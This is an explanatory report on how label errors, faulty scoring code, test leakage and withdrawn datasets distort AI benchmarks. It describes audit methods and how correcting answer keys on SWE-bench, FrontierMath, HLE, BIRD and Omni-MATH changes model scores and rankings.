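The subtraction also assumes that the models share mistakes equally often on both datasets. That is plausible for ImageNetV2, whose builders imitated the original collection, but doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the highest ratio, because its builders chose photographs that an image classifier had gotten wrong. The models agree on fewer than half of those images. The assumption may also fail for drawings and toys. GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate on ImageNet images tagged as renditions than on single-label images in general, and SigLIP2-g was 3.8 points less accurate.

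If the models share more mistakes on the new images than on ImageNet, the result may not be a lower bound. For ImageNetV2, a shared-mistake rate two points higher would reduce the estimate from 436 to about 300. The method is more useful for choosing which labels to check. The two models contradict about 758 of ImageNetV2's labels, and people could review those images much faster than all 10,000.

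### Errors passed on through code and settings

A project can use correct labels and still inherit an error through software. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for models that identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) examined 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year and found evaluation problems in at least 18. The team behind the study includes some of the benchmark's creators.

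Several projects had reused MIST, a model that turns a spectrum into a list of structural features. A second model, the decoder, then proposes a molecule with those features. When software processes several spectra together, it adds blank entries to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The model should ignore these blanks, but a bug in the published code let them affect the result.

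One trained copy of MIST, which other groups adopted, had a further problem. With a decoder called MolForge, it identified 31.75% of the test molecules when it processed 24 spectra at a time but only 10.73% when it processed them one at a time, although batch size should make no difference. With a newly trained MIST, MolForge identified 3.29%. Liu and colleagues saw signs that test data had leaked into the faulty copy's training, but they couldn't reproduce its results from the documented procedure. A group that developed a new decoder and checked only its own code would not have found the fault.

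Scoring settings caused differences of a similar size. Liu and colleagues scored one set of predictions from a model called FRIGID in several ways. Chemists identify a molecule by a 27-character code whose first 14 characters describe which atoms are connected. FRIGID was right 9.05% of the time when only those 14 characters had to match, and 4.97% when all 27 did. Matching all 27 also requires the correct arrangement of atoms in space, which a spectrum often can't reveal.

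Another measure counts the differences in chemical bonds between the predicted and true molecules. For the same predictions, it averaged about 12.6 with the software's recommended cutoff and 38.0 with a cutoff used in an earlier paper.

Other trained components can leak test answers, including the simulators some developers use to add artificial spectra to their training data. To test the risk, Liu and colleagues trained one simulator on only the benchmark's training portion and another on the whole benchmark, including the test spectra. Both then generated spectra for the same four million molecules, none of which was in the test. A MIST model trained with spectra from the first simulator ranked the correct molecule first in 40.31% of cases, compared with 43.42% for one trained with spectra from the second. The second simulator was also trained on more data, so leakage may not explain the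 whole gap. Still, a developer who excluded every test molecule could get an inflated score by using someone else's simulator.

MassSpecGym also inherited a fault from its own sources. In one of its tasks, a model must choose the true molecule from a list of candidates, each written as a line of text. The true molecules kept the formatting of the databases they came from, while the wrong candidates all had the formatting of a single program. A classifier that was given no spectra used the formatting to choose correctly 99.66% of the time. With every candidate formatted the same way, the classifier's score fell to 8.20%.

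According to Liu and colleagues, the corrections barely change the ranking of models that propose molecules from scratch, although the leader does change. MIST with MolForge scored 31.75% and FRIGID 18.29% before the corrections, compared with 3.29% and 9.05% after them. FRIGID's score fell because its earlier version relied on training molecules that its developers had selected for their similarity to the test molecules.

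### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Taking a dataset offline doesn't remove it from the projects that already have it. The most detailed evidence comes from datasets that their creators withdrew for ethical reasons rather than for wrong labels, but copies keep circulating the same way in either case.

Peng and colleagues studied MS-Celeb-1M, a face-recognition dataset, and DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Both went offline in April 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited the datasets or their derivatives, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers from 2020, largely through derived datasets. Five derived datasets containing MS-Celeb-1M images were still available, as were 20 online repositories of models trained on it. The blog post *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) cites another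 count, of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, 116 of them through derived datasets.

Some researchers knowingly used a copy of a withdrawn dataset. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) acknowledges that Microsoft had removed MS-Celeb-1M, but its experiments needed a large, realistic dataset, so they used a cleaned version that a group at Imperial College London had offered for a 2019 competition.

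Others may not have known, because neither dataset's website explained the withdrawal and Microsoft told a newspaper only that "the research challenge is over". Some benchmarks no longer have a developer who could issue a notice. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) therefore proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using, with the reasons.

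Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, hosted a collection of photographs supposedly of stroke patients. Some of them showed celebrities or people with Bell's palsy, a different cause of facial paralysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). Adrian Barnett, a medical statistician, told Kaggle that the collection was worthless, but Kaggle did not remove it. He then traced four of the photographs to a dental journal, the journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the collection down. Its page now shows an error message and gives no reason for the removal. At least two papers published in 2026 used the photographs, possibly before the removal.

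Barnett had also examined two other Kaggle datasets with Gibson, White and colleagues in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. The datasets contain patient records for predicting stroke and diabetes, and neither clearly documents where its data came from. ThePrint reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies used them. Barnett's university, QUT (2026), reports that journals have retracted seven articles.

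According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, doctors probably used three of the models built on the datasets in practice, and a patent for a medical device cites one. Developers built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. The stroke records remain on Kaggle. In July 2026, a new preprint justified using them because more than 100 articles already had. Retraction Watch points out that this figure came from Barnett's work, which had counted the articles as a warning.

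### How to search for dependents

No known method finds every dataset that inherits a standard's errors. Peng and colleagues listed the derived datasets they knew of, collected the papers that cited each one, and examined 946 papers. They came across many derived datasets that weren't on their list. In 42 of 446 cases they couldn't tell which dataset a citation referred to, and only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or similar information. None of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier. A search should therefore start again from each new derived dataset it finds, and the number it finds is a minimum.

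It helps to write down first exactly what is wrong with the standard, because wrong labels and faulty scoring code affect different projects. The search can then cover five kinds of dependent:

1. **Copies of the data.** Search for the names of the dataset and its known derivatives, including on archive sites and the pages of past competitions. Then search for the contents, since a copy may have a new name. Barnett found the dental journal's photographs with a reverse image search. Use more than one catalog, because catalogs can disappear too. Arnaud, in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, asked what had happened to datasets listed on Papers with Code, a popular index, and nobody in the thread knew.

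2. **Category lists.** Search code and label files for the category names or their WordNet codes. The images may be new, so corrected labels for the old ones won't help. Ask people to review the images on which two dissimilar models agree with each other but not with the label.

3. **Models used as labelers.** Find out whether a model supplied or suggested any labels or preference pairs, and what data that model learned from. The question applies to corrected labels as well. Volkov and colleagues warn that model suggestions may have nudged their annotators, so agreement between those models and the new labels is weak evidence that the labels are right.

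4. **Pretrained features.** Many developers start from a model that someone else trained on ImageNet and adapt it to their own task. Keras and PyTorch, two common programming libraries, include such models. Search code and model descriptions for the names of the files that hold the trained weights. License terms are a poor guide, since only three of 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M repeated its restriction to noncommercial research. Wrong validation labels don't enter a model through training, but they may have influenced which model its developers chose to release.

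5. **Metric code.** Score one file of saved predictions with both the project's code and the benchmark's reference code. Then run the model on one example at a time and again in batches, and compare the answers. It isn't enough to look for a correction in the code. Liu and colleagues warn reviewers about a version of MIST that calculates the right treatment of blank entries and then applies the old one anyway.

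## Checking whether a benchmark's answers are right

Volkov and colleagues were able to have people relabel all 50,000 ImageNet validation images because the annotators didn't need to be subject experts. Most benchmarks for language models are harder to check. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. Auditors usually examine only part of such a test, and which errors they miss depends on how they choose that part.

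### Experts re-answer a random sample

In the simplest audit, an expert answers randomly chosen questions without seeing the answer key, and a second expert investigates every disagreement with the key. Hiding the key matters because people may accept a plausible wrong answer once they have seen it.

Suppose the experts check 100 questions and find that the key is wrong on 6. The error rate for the whole benchmark is probably not exactly 6%. The Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for it, where p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of questions checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

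[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 errors in 100 questions, the range is 2.8% to 12.5%. For 60 errors in 1,000 questions, it narrows to between 4.7% and 7.6%. The formula also works when the experts find no errors. With none in 50 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 7.1%.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, including errors that fool every model, but it finds few of the individual errors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-annotation of MMLU that found errors in 6.49% of items. At that rate, the full test would have about 900 flawed questions, and a random sample of 100 would catch six or seven. To correct the answer key, auditors need a way to guess where the errors are.

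### Confident learning

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets with a method called confident learning. It uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to pick out labels for people to check:

1. Split the data into several parts. Train a classifier on all but one part, use it to predict the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction. No classifier has then seen the labels that it is helping to check.
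2. For each category, take all the examples with that label and average the probability that the classifier gives to the category. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each example, find the categories whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, keep the one with the highest probability.
4. If that category differs from the label, flag the example for human review.

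For example, suppose images labeled "7" get an average probability of 0.85 for "7". The method would flag an image labeled "1" if it got 0.92 for "7", but not if it got 0.60. The thresholds differ because a classifier gives higher probabilities for some categories than for others. On ImageNet, images labeled "laptop" might average only 0.5 for "laptop", since "notebook computer" fits the same pictures, and 0.60 would then be enough to flag an image with a different label.

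Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, on average across the ten test sets. This is a minimum because human reviewers checked only labels that the method had flagged.

Confident learning is good at finding scattered mistakes, but it can miss systematic ones, such as the wrong "diseased" labels for muscular patients, because the classifier learns them. In this form, the method needs a fixed list of categories, so it doesn't suit questions with open-ended answers.

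### Patterns in the answers of many models

Another way to find suspicious questions is to compare how strong and weak models answer them. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from exam design, describes each test taker by an ability and each question by a difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if ability is two units above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. A test taker with more ability has a better chance on every question, so if weak models get a question right more often than strong ones do, something may be wrong with the question or its answer key.

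Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to search nine benchmarks. They started from the common practice of summarizing a model by its total score. If the total contains everything that the answers reveal about ability, and answers to different questions are independent for models of equal ability, then the Rasch model must hold. Greater ability then raises the chance of success on any two questions, so models that get one right should tend to get the other right too. A negative correlation is a warning sign. The researchers used three signals:

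- **Tetrachoric correlation** compares a question with each of the others. It treats "right" and "wrong" as a hidden continuous score above or below a cutoff, and estimates how closely the hidden scores of two questions move together. The signal is the average over all the other questions.
- The **scalability coefficient** adds up how a question's results vary together with those of all the other questions, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
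- **Item-total correlation** compares the results on one question with the models' total scores.

One flawed prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, used heavy slang to ask for a scheming character who was a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that didn't recognize "bird" as slang for a woman, and wrote about actual birds, got better scores.

For each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 questions that tetrachoric correlation ranked as most suspicious. On the benchmark where this method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real flaws. Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives 84% as the precision across all nine, which is too high.

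GSM8K, a set of school word problems that other benchmarks have copied from, shows why the expert review was needed. One question asks how much money four girls raised. They raised $750, $430, $700 and $300, which adds up to $2,180, but the answer key lists $2,280 because the question's writer added $400 instead of $300. An earlier review had found that 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) were ambiguous or had a wrong answer in the key, although Truong and colleagues also give the rate as about 5%. Their own search led an expert to 16 more flawed questions.

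DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward. Scores on this easy test are high and close together, so a modest number of bad questions can move a model past most of the others.

An auditor who reads only a benchmark's questions and answer key, without any model responses, would miss errors made by the automatic grader. When people reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions, they judged about 30 to be invalid, and in roughly 28 of these the grader was at fault. On one question, it accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong.

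The statistical search takes about a minute for 1,000 questions, but it needs answers from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Precision rose as they added more models and a wider variety of them. Many models learn from similar data and make similar mistakes, so 80 models provide less information than 80 independent test takers would.

If every model fails a question because its answer key is wrong, there is no variation to correlate, so these signals can't reveal the error. A sound question can also look suspicious if it requires a skill that otherwise strong models lack. No signal found every flaw in GSM8K, and each flagged a different set of questions.

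### Auditing the tasks that models fail

Auditors can also start from the questions that good models get wrong, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem with it, then writes a fix. The fix must pass hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix.

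The 500 tasks had already passed a review in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and left out those with serious problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's second look at 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

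In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix. One task asks for a change to Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. In one of those tasks, the original programmers fixed three problems together, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

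The figure of 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks, and 82 / 500 = 16.4%

So at least about 16% of the tasks are flawed. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those are likely to include tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, since a model passes such tests easily. *MultiVerse* (2026), which describes quality checks for a different benchmark, adds that a task a model has passed can still have a defect that rejects some valid solutions.

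Later work found some tests too strict and others too weak. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read the tests for all 500 tasks, and both models judged the tests too strict in 23% of them. The share was still 5% among tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved. They also cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top submissions' solutions that the original tests had accepted.

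OpenAI's audit also found that models had been trained on some of the solutions. Every model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, a task on the Django software, had tests that required an `edit_only` parameter, which wasn't in the description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

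A model that has memorized the original fix would pass even a perfect set of tests, and its score would overstate its ability to solve new problems. Correcting the tests would not prevent this, so new or private tasks are needed. Overly strict tests usually lower scores, but a model that has memorized the original fix can pass them even when they reject other correct fixes. It gains in the same way as Model B in the earlier example, which scored points by matching the key's mistakes.

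OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but evaluates models on 484 of the tasks.

### What audits found in the recommended successor

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its builders had added a list of requirements to each task description to make the hidden tests fairer. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a blog post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from the model Claude. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. One task required a wrong solution, in which an operator meaning "is not one of" returns "false" for the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The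 correct result is "true", because 3 is not in the list.

Datacurve also reviewed attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the tests had misgraded about a third of the attempts, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in that result because it has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. That benchmark has problems too, and *TestJack* (2026) classifies the descriptions of 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks as underspecified.

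In July, OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

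The engineers and the agents disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The agents may have found fewer because a wrongly accepted solution looks like a success, leaving no failed attempt to investigate.

The benchmark's maker, Scale AI, released a revised version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, together 66% of the tasks. That figure isn't an error rate, because for 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only the files that control grading, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. But in 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the description didn't mention.

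| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks examined | Result | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 broken | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 | 249 broken | 34% |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed | 66% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | 258 with overly strict tests | 35% |

### When the auditor is a language model

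Models can examine far more tasks than experts can. Wang and colleagues used a model to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in 25.7% of them. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to over 41% in both medicine and AI safety.

The auditing model may share errors with the models being scored, since they learn from much of the same material. If the answer key contains a misconception they share, the auditor will approve the key. Even when an audit finds real flaws, it can favor some models over others. To find faulty tasks, Dan and colleagues relied partly on failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. That step could not reveal a test that rejects a reasonable solution only another company's model would write.

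Language models seem to audit benchmarks best when the questions are easy for them. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 check the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid were invalid. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, tested an auditor on harder material, programming tasks whose flaws the benchmarks' developers had acknowledged. It identified the actual flaw in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting any complaint about a flawed task as a success would have overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points, because auditors often flagged the right task for the wrong reason.

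Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems that Wang and colleagues' auditor reported, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. Because the sample is small, the Wilson interval for the 73% runs from about 60% to 83%. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the auditor found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed independently.

Auditors should also report how often they flag sound items. Aggarwal and Hu tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 112 tasks that people had found too strict and 94 that seemed sound. Together, the models flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair, so the gain from adding a second model depends on which model an auditor starts with.

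These two rates make it possible to correct the number of flags:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For SWE-bench Verified, this gives (23.4 − 4.3) / (89.3 − 4.3), or about 22%, close to the 23.4% flagged. But the false-alarm rate comes from only 94 tasks and could be as high as 10%, which would lower the estimate to 17%. The test tasks were also clear cases, and the models may do worse on borderline ones.

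For programming tasks, auditors can check a suspected defect by running code. *Veritas* (2026) counts a defect as confirmed only after running a solution that the official grader misjudges. The paper confirmed grading weaknesses in 57 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, a test of AI agents. In 33 of those, the grader accepted a solution that was nearly right but wrong.

Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the overly strict tests in the tasks they had flagged, then regraded 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% passed. Looser tests let more solutions through whether or not the originals were too strict, so the researchers also made the model loosen tests that neither auditor had flagged, and 29% passed. The higher pass rate on flagged tasks supports the flags, but it doesn't prove that every newly accepted solution is correct. The same model was also one of the auditors, so this check was only partly independent.

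Experts who work blind provide a more independent check. When Dan and colleagues rewrote a task description, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Engineers also reviewed every flag from the AI audits and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work, or about two hours for each of the 200 flagged tasks.

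Reviewers need to look at unflagged items too. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 task descriptions that omitted something the tests required. Only 25 of these repairs came from confirmed flags, and the other 94 came from a final review of the whole benchmark. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that its filter had flagged, leaving 445 unreviewed. Checking a random sample of those would have taken little extra work, but even if 50 sampled tasks had no flaws, about 30 of the 445 could still have been flawed.

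## What correcting the answers does to scores and rankings

Scores usually rise when researchers correct a benchmark, because models seldom match a wrong answer in the answer key by chance. The effect on rankings is less predictable. Rankings hardly changed on two prominent benchmarks with many errors, but on a third, the system in first place fell behind one that had ranked fourteenth.

### FrontierMath

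FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, which runs it, released a second version in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the revision corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so errors affected 42% of the benchmark. The rate was similar in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) and the other three (128 of 300).

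Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". After the corrections, all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model at the time, ranked first with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If no model could earn a point on a flawed problem, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version.

Earlier checks had suggested far fewer errors. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), published when Epoch AI announced the benchmark, reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's later article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

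Epoch AI's announcements of the revision don't explain the gap between the two reviews' error rates, but an unlucky sample is not a plausible cause. If 42% of problems are flawed, a random sample of just 20 will contain at most one flawed problem about 3 times in 10,000. The second reviewers probably missed most of the errors. If the true rate was already 42%, they caught about one in eight, though this estimate is rough because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the two reviews may have counted different faults.

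The errors probably went unnoticed because the problems are so difficult. A reviewer can read a solution and be convinced by it much faster than they can solve the problem independently. Reviewers in 2024 also had little help from models, none of which could solve more than 2% of the problems. By May 2026 models were much stronger, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the final figure was 42%. The earlier error figure of 2% counted only errors that Epoch AI had come across and not yet fixed, so it was never an estimate of the true rate.

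### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked it in two stages.

In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Internal experts then made the final decision, accepting a question only if they had positive evidence that both its wording and its answer were sound. They accepted 668 questions unchanged.

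In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs that preserved what each question was meant to test. Internal experts then chose between the proposals or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", for example because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

One corrected answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave a rate below 1, on the grounds that different hardware routines round numbers differently. The formula that defines the technique gives a rate of exactly 1.

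Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had a wrong answer. Some had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The published results allow a better estimate of how many questions had a fault that did. Scores on questions with a corrected statement or answer rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, and scores on the whole test rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, then

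share of questions changed = gain on all questions / gain on changed questions

This gives 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, for GPT-5.2 and between 24% and 29% for the other models. The evaluation used only questions without images, so about a quarter of those questions had a faulty statement or answer, not counting any faults among the uncertain questions.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
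|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The correction broke a tie but otherwise left the ranking on the whole test unchanged. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. Alibaba's researchers had an interest in the result because the company makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max had one of the smaller gains.

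Flawed questions also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong when the key was mistaken. Zhai and colleagues had each model state its confidence and measured how far this differed from its accuracy. On the changed questions, the mismatch for GPT-5.2 fell from 63 to 28 after correction.

### Corrections that start from the models' failures

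Other corrections have produced even larger gains. Sous (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks and separate the models' real mistakes from grading errors, wrong reference answers and unclear questions. Most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong were not physics mistakes. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE's physics questions and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark.

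The corrected scores cover only the questions the physicists kept, so part of each gain may come from dropping questions rather than correcting answers. The scores may also be too high if the physicists examined mostly questions that models had failed, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, and left wrongly accepted answers in place.

The same concern applies when models choose which labels people recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used a group of language models to flag suspicious labels in four factual-consistency datasets, which test whether a text agrees with its source. They found many label errors, and correcting them raised the models' scores significantly, so they concluded that many supposed model mistakes were label errors. That is plausible, but the models would not have flagged errors they share with the labels.

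### Text-to-SQL

In text-to-SQL tests, a model turns a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The software runs the model's query and one written by annotators, and the model gets a point if the results match.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, audited two of these tests with an AI agent that ran its own queries to check each example. SQL experts reviewed everything the agent flagged and then looked for similar errors elsewhere. Jin and Zhu reported errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, where an earlier human audit had found 161. In Spider 2.0-Snow, they reported errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public answers (62.8%), even though its builders had already corrected it twice.

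One Spider query swaps latitude and longitude, so it looks up the weather in northwestern Ukraine instead of the Persian Gulf. The most common problem in both tests was a misunderstanding of the database. The error rates also include ambiguous questions, which account for 30% of the flawed examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 24% in Spider.

Jin and Zhu randomly sampled 100 examples from the larger BIRD development set and corrected 48 of them. They then ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on the original and corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. On average, a system passed 16.4 examples it had previously failed and failed 8.0 it had previously passed.

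CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL rose from fourteenth to fifth, passing Contextual-SQL, which fell from first to seventh. GSR dropped from fourth to thirteenth even though its score increased by 3%, because the other systems that improved gained 21% on average.

Jin and Zhu compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The ranking on the original sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample. With 16 systems, the uncertainty around 0.32 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so the old ranking may be almost no help in predicting the new one.

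The corrected ranking isn't definitive either. With 100 examples, each answer is worth one percentage point. Jin and Zhu also rewrote 19 of the questions, so the original and corrected rankings are based on partly different questions. Another reasonable correction of the same sample, in which human experts changed only the SQL, produced a noticeably different ranking, with a correlation of just 0.59 with the fully corrected one.

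### Errors made by the judge

Scores on open-ended questions also depend on how well the grader, often another language model called a judge, compares a response with the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined the questions and the judge separately on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

A mathematician went through all the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%), partly to fix formatting, and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for this kind of scoring. Most of the tagged problems ask for a proof or an estimate, or depend on an image. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" but includes no figure. GPT-5 correctly replied that it needed the figure, and the judge marked this reply wrong.

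Ballon and colleagues then scored five models' answers to the other 4,181 problems twice, once with the benchmark's original judge, Omni-Judge, and once with GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge, even though the models' answers and the answer key hadn't changed. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge's scores ranged from 12 points below GPT-5 mini's to about 4 points above, depending on the model.

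The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians reviewed 100 of these. In 14 cases the dataset was at fault, usually because of a wrong or incomplete reference answer. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mainly because it misjudged whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent.

The cleaning had not included a check of the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, a better judge can enforce it more strictly and deny a model points for a correct answer. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs but omits others, such as 9 and 2, which work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the reference answer as correct and rejected it.

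### What decides whether the order survives

A benchmark's error rate alone doesn't predict how much correcting its answers will change the ranking of models. FrontierMath and the BIRD sample had similar error rates, but only BIRD's ranking changed substantially.

| Benchmark | Items affected | Change in scores | Change in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 42% | Higher across the board | Similar order |
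| HLE, text-only questions | About 26% | +7.8 to +11.5 points | No reversals among seven models |
| BIRD, sample of 100 | 48% | −7% to +31%, relative | Up to nine places either way |
| Omni-MATH | 14.6% edited, 5.6% tagged | Depends on the judge | New leader with a different judge |

What matters for two models is how differently they gain from the corrections:

change in lead = share of items changed × difference between the two models' gains on those items

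On HLE, GPT-5.2 gained 8.1 points more than Gemini 3 Pro on the changed questions. Those questions made up about 26% of the test, so Gemini's overall lead shrank by about 2 points, from 7 to about 5. On the BIRD sample, CHESS gained 19 points overall while SFT CodeS-15B lost 4, which changed the gap between them by 23 points.

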